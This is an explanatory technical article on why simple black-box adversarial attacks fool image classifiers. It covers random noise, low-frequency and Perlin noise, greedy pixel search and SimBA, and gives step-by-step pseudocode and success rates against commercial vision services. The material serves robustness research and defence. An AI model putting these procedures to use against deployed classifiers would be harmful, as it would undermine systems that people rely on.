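# Why simple black-box attacks fool neural networks: random noise, bandit methods and local linearity

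## What the attacker sees and what local linearity means

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a score for each class. The altered photograph looks unchanged to a person, but a wrong class now has the highest score. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute such an alteration quickly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the answers, which is harder but still manageable. Some successful methods are crude. The attacker adds random perturbations and keeps those that lower the correct class's score. A few thousand submissions are usually enough, even though a small colour photograph contains more than a hundred thousand numbers that could be changed. This works mostly because, when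 the changes to the image are small, the score changes almost in proportion to them.

Attacks on machine learning are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the early known instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed in 2004 by two groups who showed that linear spam filters have adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen class, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. They also noticed that a perturbation computed for one network often fools another, even one trained on different images. Their search needed the network's weights and a slow optimisation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial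 Examples*, replaced it with a single step and gave a reason why one step should be enough. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, then fooled a network hosted by the company MetaMind without access to its weights, using only the labels it returned.

### Budgets and queries

An image is a vector x of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. The attacker picks a perturbation v with d coordinates and submits x + v. The size of v must be limited, or the attacker could swap in a different picture. An l-infinity budget of e allows each coordinate to change by at most e. An l2 budget limits the Euclidean length of v, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

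These budgets allow quite different changes to an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of l2 length 1. Changing every coordinate by 1/255, one brightness level in an 8-bit image, gives a length of √150,528/255, or about 1.5, and nobody would see it.

The adversarial distance r* is the l2 length of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so in practice the best attack gives an upper bound. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran several attacks on three networks, using 250 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled images. The strongest attack that used the networks' weights found perturbations with a median length of roughly 0.11 to 0.17, when the reported error per coordinate is converted to a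 length on the 0-to-1 scale. That is far less than one brightness level per coordinate.

A query is one input sent to the model and the answer read back. The possible attacks depend on what that answer contains. In a score-based attack, it includes the class probabilities or the logits, the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities. In a label-only attack, also called "decision-based", the attacker learns only the winning class. Brendel and colleagues argue that this is the more realistic case, because deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. Label-only attacks usually need more queries, often up to tens of thousands of very similar ones, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). NIST gives a much lower figure, typically under 1,000, for recent black-box techniques in general. Query counts depend heavily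 on how large a perturbation the attacker will accept, so they are hard to interpret unless that limit is also reported.

Papernot and colleagues used a transfer attack instead. They asked the target to label a small set of images and trained a substitute network on the answers. They then moved those images in directions that changed the substitute's output, had the target label the new images too, and retrained. They had also tried training the substitute on plain Gaussian noise, but it learned nothing. They computed perturbations on the substitute, whose weights they knew, and sent the perturbed images to the target. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of them, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. Transfer is less dependable in targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries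 and Information* (2018) cites an attack on the image-recognition service Clarifai in which only 18% of targeted examples transferred.

A transfer attack computes its gradient on a different network, while the random attacks measure the target's own outputs. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) therefore presents its attack as the more direct method, since it doesn't need a second model or depend on adversarial examples transferring from one network to another.

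### Margin, gradient and alignment

Score-based attacks try to lower a single number, usually the margin. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) defines the margin as the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The network classifies the image correctly while the margin is positive, so the attack succeeds once it pushes the margin below zero. From here on, f(x) stands for the margin at x.

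The input gradient g is the vector of rates at which the margin changes with each coordinate of the image. It points in the direction in which the margin increases fastest, so the ideal attack moves directly against it. Some attacks use the training loss instead, and these move with the gradient because the loss rises as the classification gets worse. The alignment of a direction is the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient. An alignment of 1 or −1 means that the direction points along or directly against the gradient, and 0 means that moving in that direction initially leaves the margin unchanged. Only the absolute value of the cosine matters, because an attacker can always reverse a direction. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) formalizes the goal of a black-box attack as finding, with a limited number of queries, a unit vector whose expected inner product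 with the true gradient is as large as possible.

### Linear within what radius?

Local linearity means that the gradient at x predicts the margin at nearby points:

f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + g·v

How good the prediction is depends on how quickly the gradient itself changes. Suppose that between any two points the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between them. This L is the smoothness constant, and Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, make the same assumption in their analysis of a defence. Now walk from x to x + v, a distance s. After a fraction t of the way the gradient differs from g by at most L·t·s, so the slope along the path differs from the predicted slope by no more than that. Adding up these differences over the whole path gives the bound

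|f(x + v) − f(x) − g·v| ≤ L·s²/2

The predicted change grows with s and the possible error grows with s squared, so the claim that a network is locally linear is incomplete without a radius.

An example with invented numbers shows that the direction of a step matters as well as its length. Let g have length 1 and let L = 0.1. A perfectly aligned step of length 1 should lower the margin by 1, with an error of at most 0.05. At length 20, the predicted drop is 20, but the error could also be 20, so the margin might not fall at all. If the alignment is only 0.01, a step of length 1 has a predicted drop of 0.01 and an error of up to 0.05, so the margin could rise. At length 0.1, the predicted drop is 0.001 and the error is at most 0.0005, so the margin must fall. Random directions in high dimension are badly aligned, so they need short steps.

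The bound is an idealisation for real networks. Most of them are made of exactly linear pieces, and the gradient jumps where the pieces meet, so no finite L holds. Javeri and colleagues note that an attacker who averages over Gaussian displacements in effect sees a smoothed version of the loss, and a finite L is a reasonable assumption for the smoothed function. L also bounds only the curvature of the score surface. The decision boundary, the set of points where the margin is zero, has its own curvature, which matters more for label-only attacks.

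### The linear explanation and the one-step attack

Early guesses about adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the reverse, starting from a model with no nonlinearity in it at all. Take a linear score w·x and add a perturbation v. The score changes by w·v, the sum of each weight times the change in its coordinate. If no coordinate may change by more than e, the largest increase comes from changing every coordinate by the full e, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each coordinate then contributes e times the absolute value of its weight, and the total is

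e·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = e·‖w‖₁

The sum in brackets is the l1 norm of the weights. If the average absolute weight is m, the change in the score is e·m·d. The effect therefore grows with the number of coordinates d, even though the perturbation's l-infinity size stays at e. For d = 150,528 and e = 1/255, the change is about 590·m, the same as changing about 590 coordinates of average absolute weight from black to white. Reversing all the signs in the perturbation lowers the score by the same amount.

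Growth in proportion to d assumes that the average weight stays the same size as d increases. If the l2 norm of the weight vector stays fixed instead, the l1 norm grows at most with the square root of d, which is still a factor of 388 in this example.

For a deep network Goodfellow and colleagues put the input gradient in the place of the weights. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every coordinate by e in the direction that hurts. In terms of the margin:

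x_adv = x − e·sign(g)

Local linearity predicts a drop of e·‖g‖₁ from the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that changes each pixel by e according to the sign of the gradient g. On a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, where the calculation is exact, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at e = 0.25. At the same e, a more complex network called a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network reached an error rate of 87.15% at e = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

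A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, so it is not a small step, although the digits stay readable because they are essentially black and white. A high error rate at that distance shows only that the gradient at the starting point still gives a useful direction that far out, not that the first-order prediction was accurate there. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) goes further and rejects the linear explanation because the step crosses many separate linear pieces.

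For random attacks, the more important consequence of the linear view is that adversarial examples fill broad regions. Szegedy and colleagues had pictured them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, a perturbation only needs to have a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss and be large enough. If the margin is exactly linear, half of all directions meet the first condition, so finding a direction that works is easy, and the difficulty is the size of the perturbation.

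Ilyas and colleagues measured how well an attack works with a poor direction. They ran the one-step sign attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with e = 0.05, using the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the coordinates and random signs for the rest. The network still misclassified more than 60% of the images. Local linearity can explain this result. The random signs cancel on average, so the expected drop in the margin is a fifth of the full attack's, the same as for an attack with every sign correct and e = 0.01. An attacker can compensate for poor alignment with a longer perturbation, as long as the budget and the linear radius allow it.

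### What randomness can be for

Random numbers play three different parts in these attacks, and it is easy to run them together.

An attacker can add random noise without using feedback, querying the model only to check whether the label has changed. The noise is typically isotropic, meaning that it favours no direction, such as independent Gaussian noise on every coordinate. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise with zero mean has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so on average it does not change the margin. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's simplest attack, a strong change to one randomly chosen pixel, also uses no feedback, although its noise is far from isotropic.

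With feedback, the attacker can test each random step before keeping it. The attacker draws a random direction u, queries x + μu for some step size μ, and moves there if the margin fell. Otherwise, the attacker stays at x and draws again. Each candidate takes one query, and the attacker uses only the sign of the change in the margin. The perturbation is the sum of the accepted steps. Local linearity lets the small gains add up, because a direction that lowers the margin at the start still lowers it after other steps have moved the image.

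Or the attacker can use random directions purely as measurements. A probe is a query at a slightly displaced input, made to learn how the score changes in that direction. The difference (f(x + δu) − f(x))/δ approximates g·u, the slope along u. Javeri and colleagues write the standard estimator as an average over m such probes:

ĝ = (1/m) · Σ [(f(x + δuᵢ) − f(x))/δ] · uᵢ

The attacker weights each random direction by its measured slope to form the gradient estimate ĝ, then takes a step against ĝ. This uses the size of each change as well as its sign, and the probes are never added to the perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues note that a smaller displacement δ gives a more accurate slope in principle but a less reliable one in practice, because rounding and noise obscure tiny differences. Some defences rely on this by making local gradients useless to an attacker, which is called gradient masking.

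### A running example

We can compare these methods on equal terms in an artificial case where the margin is exactly linear, so that f(x + v) = f(x) + g·v for every v and L = 0. Let d = 150,528 and r* = 1, and suppose pixel values have no minimum or maximum. The attacker has 10,000 queries, the limit Ilyas and colleagues set in their experiments.

For a linear margin, the shortest path to zero runs against the gradient, so r* equals f(x) divided by the length of g. If lengths are measured in units of r*, rescaling the scores makes both f(x) and the length of g equal to 1. A perturbation of length s and alignment a, with its sign chosen to lower the margin, then lowers it by a·s, so the attacker needs a length of 1/a. For a network with an adversarial distance of 0.15, every length is multiplied by 0.15.

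An attacker who has the weights has alignment 1 and needs a perturbation of length 1. The one-step sign attack does a little worse because it ignores the sizes of the gradient's coordinates. If those coordinates follow a normal distribution, its alignment is about 0.80 and it needs a length of about 1.25. A black-box attacker could also reach alignment 1 by measuring the slope along each coordinate in turn, but that takes 150,529 queries, about fifteen times the 10,000 allowed. With 10,000 queries, the attacker can measure fewer than 7% of the independent directions in the space. We still have to work out how long a perturbation each method needs to bring the margin to zero.

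## Random noise without feedback

An attacker who adds noise without feedback learns nothing from a failed draw and can only draw again. If the margin is linear, we can calculate how often a draw succeeds.

### The normal law

Suppose the attacker adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the input's d coordinates. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d independent terms, so when d is large it varies little relative to its mean. For d = 150,528, nearly all draws have a length within about half a percent of σ√d. We can therefore treat the noise as having a fixed length N, with σ = N/√d.

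The margin changes by g·v, the sum of each gradient coordinate times the noise on that coordinate. Each term is normal with mean zero, and a sum of independent normal variables is also normal, with a variance equal to the sum of theirs. The change in the margin therefore has mean zero and standard deviation

σ·‖g‖ = N·‖g‖/√d

where ‖g‖ is the l2 length of the gradient. The noise succeeds when it lowers the margin by more than f(x), which on a linear margin equals r*·‖g‖. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

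P(misclassified) = Φ(−r*·√d/N)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

In the running example, r* = 1 and √d = 388. A single draw succeeds 1% of the time when 388/N = 2.33, which requires noise of length N ≈ 167. If the attacker can try 10,000 draws, only one has to succeed. The lowest of 10,000 standard normal values is about 3.85 below zero on average, so the typical length needed is 388/3.85, or about 101, compared with 1 for an attacker who has the weights.

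More queries barely help, because the tail of the normal distribution is thin. A million draws would only reduce the required noise length to about 80. Longer noise helps more, but a single draw still succeeds at most half the time, since half of all directions raise the margin.

For a network with an adversarial distance of 0.15, noise 101 times as long has a length of about 15, which is a standard deviation of ten brightness levels on each colour value. The photograph would look visibly grainy, but anyone could still recognise it.

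The formula accounts for only the nearest boundary. A network with many classes has many boundaries, and noise can push an image across any of them, so the true chance of a crossing can be higher. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) identifies this as a source of underestimation in an early use of the normal distribution, which predicted the error rate on noisy handwritten digits from the minimum perturbations of the clean ones. The predictions fitted the measured rates well. They required the whole distribution of minimum perturbations, because the average doesn't show how many images lie close to a boundary.

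### The best perturbation in a random subspace

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies a case between pure noise and a full adversarial attack. The perturbation is the shortest one within a random m-dimensional subspace that changes the label. When m = 1, the subspace is a single random line through the image, and when m equals the input dimension d, the perturbation is the ordinary adversarial one.

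On a linear margin the best direction in the subspace is the projection of the gradient onto it. A random subspace captures about m/d of the gradient's squared length, so the projection has length √(m/d)·‖g‖, and the perturbation must be longer by the inverse of that factor:

length needed ≈ √(d/m)·r*

If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs to move only ten times the adversarial distance. The estimate is accurate once m is in the hundreds. For a single line it gives only the order of magnitude, √d, because lines differ a lot in how well they align with the adversarial direction.

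Real decision boundaries are curved, and Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature by the radius R of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it, taken at the point where that ball is smallest. Their theorem requires R to be at least 5·(d/m)·r*, and somewhat more when m is small. This limits how far the boundary bends over the distance the perturbation travels. The perturbation reaches the boundary after a distance s of about √(d/m)·r*, over which a boundary of radius R bends by about s²/(2R). With the smallest R the theorem allows, the bend is a tenth of r*. The radius must be at least 500 times the adversarial distance for m = d/100, and more than 750,000 times for a single random line in the running example.

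They tested the law on LeNet, a small early convolutional network, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and on two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, using ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images per network, they drew a new random subspace, searched it for the shortest successful perturbation and divided its length by the predicted one. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 down to m = d/100, and never exceeded 1.04 for the two VGG networks. They also tried a non-random subspace made of shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with d/m = 228. It still contained a perturbation that fooled the network and that a viewer could not see.

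These ratios are strong evidence for m = d/100 and above, but weaker evidence for pure noise. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary instead of measuring R, which is very hard to estimate in high dimension. The boundary in these slices looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes meet. The curvature in the slices met the theorem's condition for m around d/1000, which is still far from the single line (m = 1) of pure noise.

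The search also used the network's gradients, so a black-box attacker can't copy it directly. In the running example, the best of 10,000 random draws needs a length of 101, while the best combination of the same draws, which span a subspace with m = 10,000, needs only √(150,528/10,000), or about 3.9. An attacker who tries the draws one at a time and doesn't record how the margin responds loses most of the benefit of combining them.

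### Flatness at the distance that noise travels

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) provides the missing evidence for single random directions. It examines how large the noise must be to change the label with a chosen probability. It replaces the ball condition with the assumption that, as far out as the noise reaches, the boundary lies between two parallel planes, one slightly nearer than r* and one slightly farther. This assumption also covers boundaries with corners, such as those of networks built from linear pieces.

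They tested their estimate on VGG-19 with 200 ImageNet images and noise ranging from sparse to dense, and found the noise length at which 1.5% of draws changed the label. The estimate contains one constant, which they had fitted on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. With the same constant, it predicted this length for VGG-19 with good accuracy for every kind of noise. So the network's decision boundary behaves as if it were nearly flat, at least in random directions, even at hundreds of times the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

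The gap is similar under an l-infinity budget. If the attacker changes every coordinate by e with a random sign, the margin changes with a standard deviation of e·‖g‖, whereas the one-step sign attack lowers it by e·‖g‖₁. If the gradient's coordinates follow a normal distribution, e·‖g‖₁ is about 310 times e·‖g‖ in the running example, and random signs need a budget 133 times that of the sign attack for a 1% chance of success.

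The same arithmetic explains why ordinary image degradation does so little harm. Rounding pixel values acts much like adding uniform noise, so Franceschi and colleagues used their formula to predict how coarsely they could round an image before VGG-19's classification changed. For most images, three bits per colour value (eight levels) were enough to keep the classification the same.

### Noise that favours some directions

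Isotropic noise spends nearly all of its length on directions that barely affect the margin. An attacker who has some idea of where the gradient lies can do better. Suppose the attacker confines the noise to a subspace of dimension m that holds a fraction ρ of the gradient's squared length. Each of the m directions now gets noise with standard deviation N/√m, and the part of the gradient inside the subspace has length √ρ·‖g‖. The standard deviation of the margin change is therefore N·‖g‖·√(ρ/m). Compared with isotropic noise of the same length, the confined noise is more effective by a factor of

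√(ρ·d/m)

This is a special case of a result that Franceschi and colleagues prove for Gaussian noise with any covariance. A randomly chosen subspace has ρ ≈ m/d, which makes the factor 1, so restricting the noise to it gains nothing. Reducing the number of dimensions helps only if the subspace contains more than its proportional share of the gradient (ρ > m/d).

In another experiment, on 30,000 images, Franceschi and colleagues put all the noise on nearly white pixels. The noise length needed to fool the classifier mostly fell within the predicted range of half to twice √d·r*, but exceeded it for some images with many white pixels. They suspect this happens because white pixels often belong to the background. If the background matters less to the classifier, ρ is smaller than m/d for those pixels.

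Attackers most often use the subspace of low spatial frequencies. The discrete cosine transform, used in JPEG compression, writes an image as a sum of waves, and the low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, reasoned that natural images carry most of their content in these waves, so a trained network should respond to them strongly. They added random noise of fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how often ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, changed its answer. Ordinary pixel noise changed the answer least often. Noise limited to about the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves 2,352 dimensions, or d/64, changed it most often.

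Their other results allow a rough estimate of ρ. They ran an optimised attack with access to the weights, and the mean squared error of the perturbation was 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ in the full space and 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ in this subspace. If the margin is linear, restricting the attack to a subspace multiplies the squared length of the best perturbation by 1/ρ. The ratio of 2.5 therefore suggests ρ ≈ 0.4, so low-frequency noise should be about √(0.4 × 64) ≈ 5 times as effective. In the running example, the best of 10,000 draws would need a length of about 20 instead of 101. These figures are imprecise. The same calculation gives a factor of 6.6 for the lowest sixteenth of the frequencies, but the lowest eighth did better in the noise test.

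In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) asked whether the benefit came from the low frequencies or just from the smaller search space. They varied which frequencies the perturbation could contain and saw improvements only when it kept the low ones, as expected from the formula. They also found that low-frequency perturbations are visible at an l-infinity budget of 16/255, so perturbations of equal length can differ in visibility.

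*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. CLIP's loss gradient is strong at middle and high frequencies, and attacks confined to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do the damage that high-frequency attacks did with 2/255. Random noise could still benefit from being confined to low frequencies. If ρ is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the allowed frequencies, an attacker who has the weights needs a perturbation 1/√ρ times larger under the restriction. Random noise, however, gains whenever ρ exceeds m/d, the allowed frequencies' share of the dimensions, even if ρ is small. If the eightfold difference also held for l2 lengths, ρ for the low frequencies would be very roughly 1/64, and random noise would benefit only if they made up less than 1/64 of the dimensions.

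The answer probably depends on the network. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) measures how much of the input gradient's spectrum lies in the upper half of the frequency range. A flat spectrum would score 0.5. Ordinary networks average about 0.48, and networks trained to resist adversarial examples about 0.28. ResNet50 scores 0.55. This is hard to reconcile with the ρ of 0.4 estimated above for the same architecture, although the score uses logarithms of the magnitudes and cannot be converted into a share of squared length. The vision transformer ViT-B/16, which uses attention instead of convolutions, scores 0.37. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) similarly finds that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples fool convolutional networks, while the low and middle frequencies fool transformers.

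Attackers still use low-frequency noise, including in methods that use feedback. *GSBA^K* (2025) draws its noise from the 9,408 lowest-frequency dimensions out of 150,528. By the formula, this noise beats isotropic noise on any network whose gradient has more than 6.25% of its squared length in those dimensions.

### Procedural noise

Structured noise can also come from computer graphics. Perlin noise interpolates between random values on a grid to imitate natural textures, and Gabor noise adds up many small striped patches. Each has only four adjustable parameters. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested both on 5,000 ImageNet images with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. They compared 1,000 random patterns of each kind with 10,000 draws of random-sign noise, counting the network as fooled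 on an image if any draw produced a wrong label.

| Share of images misclassified | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 29.4% | 25.9% | 22.3% |
| Random signs, 10,000 draws | 57.1% | 55.7% | 46.8% |
| Gabor, 1,000 draws | 97.7% | 96.2% | 89.2% |
| Perlin, 1,000 draws | 98.3% | 96.3% | 93.6% |

The random-sign row lets us check the normal law. The best of 10,000 such draws should fool the network on every image whose adversarial distance is below 3.85 × 16/255, or 0.24. Brendel and colleagues found median distances of 0.11 to 0.17, so well over half of the images should be below this threshold. But the noise fooled Inception v3 on only about 32% of the images it had classified correctly, and VGG-19 on 39%. The law gets the scale right but overestimates the attacker's success here. Part of the reason may be that Co and colleagues cut off pixel values at black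 and white, which shortens the noise.

Perlin noise did far better with a tenth of the draws. Random signs already use the full budget on every coordinate, so the gain cannot come from length, and the direction of the noise must matter. The ρ formula probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though. Half of the Perlin patterns, each used alone, produced errors on more than 57% of all images for Inception v3, so they hardly depend on the gradient at a particular image. Co and colleagues suggest that the patterns activate simple texture detectors in the early layers. Some of the wrong labels support this, since the most effective Gabor pattern often made the network label images "window screen". Low frequencies are not the common factor, because broader stripes made Gabor noise more effective, but finer bands worked better for Perlin noise on the networks without adversarial training. *Guessing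 Smart* (2018) also argues that Perlin patterns contain more adversarial directions than normal noise, and uses them in a label-only search.

### Predicting the adversarial distance from errors in noise

The normal law can also be run backwards. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of noisy copies of an image wrong at a standard deviation of σ per coordinate, a linear margin implies

r* = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

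Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to ask whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close to the original images. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the noise has a length of about 5.54, more than twenty times that distance. We should therefore expect a classifier that makes rare mistakes on heavily distorted images to have adversarial examples whose changes are too small to see.

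They compared this prediction with the nearest error that an iterative gradient attack could find, for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Most results lay close to the linear prediction, but each plotted point is a median over a group of 50 images, and individual images can lie far from the prediction. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", which predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, but an attack free to choose any wrong class found one at 0.024.

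Ford and colleagues also cite the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which requires no assumption about the network. By this theorem, if the error rate in noise is μ (below one half), the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ). The bound applies only to images that are already noisy, so a classifier could satisfy it with all its errors far from the clean image, in the region where the noise lands. To conclude that the clean image has an adversarial example nearby, one must also assume that the boundary is flat.

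One known exception is a network trained against adversarial examples on handwritten digits. It resists small l-infinity perturbations, but Ford and colleagues found that its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which makes its response far from linear. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and training on noisy images each improved both adversarial distance and accuracy in noise, but adversarial training improved the distance more and noise training improved the accuracy more.

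In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained networks on an artificial visual task where they knew the true class boundary. With nearly unlimited training data, ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, on images that people also find hard, while adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere. Training with Gaussian noise reduced adversarial errors about as much as restricting the attack to realistic images, which cut them by 90%. The effect of noise training fits well with Ford and colleagues' account, but the difference in where the errors occur is a reason not to treat all mistakes as one phenomenon.

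A classifier that makes no mistakes in a noise test may still be easy to attack. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) distinguishes a noise test, which estimates the probability that noise leaves the label unchanged, from adversarial robustness, which requires that probability to be exactly 1. In the running example, noise of length 50 changes the label about four times in 10¹⁵ draws. No feasible number of random queries would reveal the error, although a perturbation of length 1 can produce it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) turns noise tests into guarantees, but the guarantees apply to a different classifier, one that adds noise to its input many times and returns the most common answer.

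## Keeping the random steps that lower the score

An attacker who can read the score can keep each random step that lowers it slightly and continue from there, rather than relying on a single random draw to succeed. Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization*, trace this kind of search to the 1960s, when the method was to sample a random point near the current one and move there if it was better.

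### Random pixels and local search

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's random-pixel attack uses no feedback, and every trial starts again from the original image. On CIFAR-10, at the strongest setting, almost 80% of the pixels they tried changed the label. But that setting pushed the pixel far outside the valid range, so the result could not be saved as an image. On ImageNet they changed a random set of 50 pixels at a time, about a thousandth of the picture.

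Their second attack, a greedy local search, uses the score and keeps every pixel value within the valid range. In the first round, the attacker picks a random 10% of the pixels, changes each one separately, and records the probability of the true class, using one query per pixel. The attacker then permanently changes the five pixels whose changes lowered that probability most. In the next round, the attacker tests at most 500 pixels from small squares around those five. The search ends when the label changes or after 150 rounds, so it changes at most 750 pixels.

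For each set of images, the table gives the range over the two to four networks attacked. The error after the attack includes images that the network already got wrong, so the fourth column gives the share of initially correctly classified images that the attack caused the network to misclassify, calculated from the two error rates.

| Images | Error before | Error after | Correct images fooled | Pixels changed |
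|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3–0.4% | 91–93% | 91–93% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12–20% | 98% | 97% | 3.0–3.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5–10% | 81–97% | 80–97% | 4.1–5.4% |
| STL-10 (96 × 96 photographs) | 27–44% | 53–66% | 27–53% | 1.1–1.2% |
| ImageNet | 46–59% | 72–94% | 48–85% | 0.40–0.55% |

The attack needs many queries, about 5,000 in the first round alone on ImageNet. It had to change around 200 pixels in the average image, which takes 40 rounds at five pixels each and could bring the total to about 25,000 queries.

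Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report that local search beat the one-step sign attack on most networks, even though the sign attack uses the network's weights. I would not read much into this comparison. In their set-up, the sign attack found no adversarial examples on several networks, and on one digit classifier it raised the error rate only from 0.33% to 1.65% at e = 0.2. Goodfellow and colleagues had reached an error rate of 89.4% on handwritten digits with a slightly larger perturbation.

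### Does local search follow the gradient?

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe each round as an implicit approximation to the gradient. The published version, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, makes the stronger claim that the search constructs a numerical approximation to the gradient. The idea behind this is sound. If a test changes one colour value by a small amount, the score changes by that amount times one coordinate of the gradient. Ranking the tested pixels by how much the score fell would then rank them by the size of their gradient coordinates.

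They checked this with a saliency map, which ranks pixels by the true derivative of the class probability. The top 10% of the ranking contained a little over 23% of the pixels the search had changed. With about 200 pixels per image, the excess over 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The overlap is still low for a method that is supposed to approximate the gradient. In the first round, the search picks the best five of about 5,000 candidates, and a good approximation would put nearly all of these picks in the top 10%.

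The size of the changes is probably one reason. A derivative describes the effect of very small changes, but the search places no limit on the size of the changes it tests, and the ones it keeps are large. On one ImageNet network, the average change per colour value was 0.29 units over the whole image, but only 0.43% of the pixels changed, so each changed value moved by about 67 units on average. If the values span 255 units, as is usual for such networks, the perturbation has an l2 length of at least 6.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is 40 to 60 times the median adversarial distances that Brendel and colleagues found.

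### SimBA, line by line

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the search for good pixels and kept almost any random step that helped. Their attack, SimBA, takes fewer than 20 lines of code. The attacker chooses a step size μ and a set of orthonormal directions, which means that each direction has length 1 and every two are perpendicular. In the simplest set, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The attack then runs as follows:

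1. Query the original image and record the probability of the true class. The perturbation starts at zero.
2. Draw a direction q at random from those not yet used.
3. Query the current image with μq added. If the probability fell, keep the change, record the new probability and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, query the current image with μq subtracted, and keep that change if the probability fell.
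5. If neither change helped, discard q. Return to step 2 unless the label has changed.

Since the attacker never reuses a direction, no step can undo an earlier one. The length of the perturbation is also easy to calculate. The kept steps are perpendicular and each has length μ, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add. After T kept steps,

‖δ‖² = μ² + μ² + … + μ² = T·μ², so ‖δ‖ = μ·√T

where δ is the perturbation. If T counts the discarded directions as well, μ√T is an upper bound.

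### Why the small gains add up

Suppose the margin is exactly linear, with gradient g. Adding μq changes it by μ·(g·q), and subtracting μq changes it by the same amount in the other direction, so one of the two signs lowers the margin unless q is perpendicular to g. The first sign the attacker tries works half the time. The attacker then needs only one query, and otherwise needs two, for an average of 1.5 queries per step.

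Each step lowers the margin by μ·|g·q|. As with random noise, g·q is close to normal, here with standard deviation ‖g‖/√d. The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π), about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so T steps lower the margin by about

T·μ·‖g‖·√(2/(πd))

The alignment of the whole perturbation is this drop divided by ‖g‖ and by the length μ√T:

alignment ≈ √(2T/(πd))

A single step has an average alignment of only about 0.002 when d = 150,528. The alignment improves with every step, because the drop in the margin grows in proportion to T while the length grows only with √T. Adding more random draws together without feedback doesn't improve the alignment, because the useful parts of the draws have random signs and mostly cancel. SimBA uses queries to choose the signs so that the useful parts add up.

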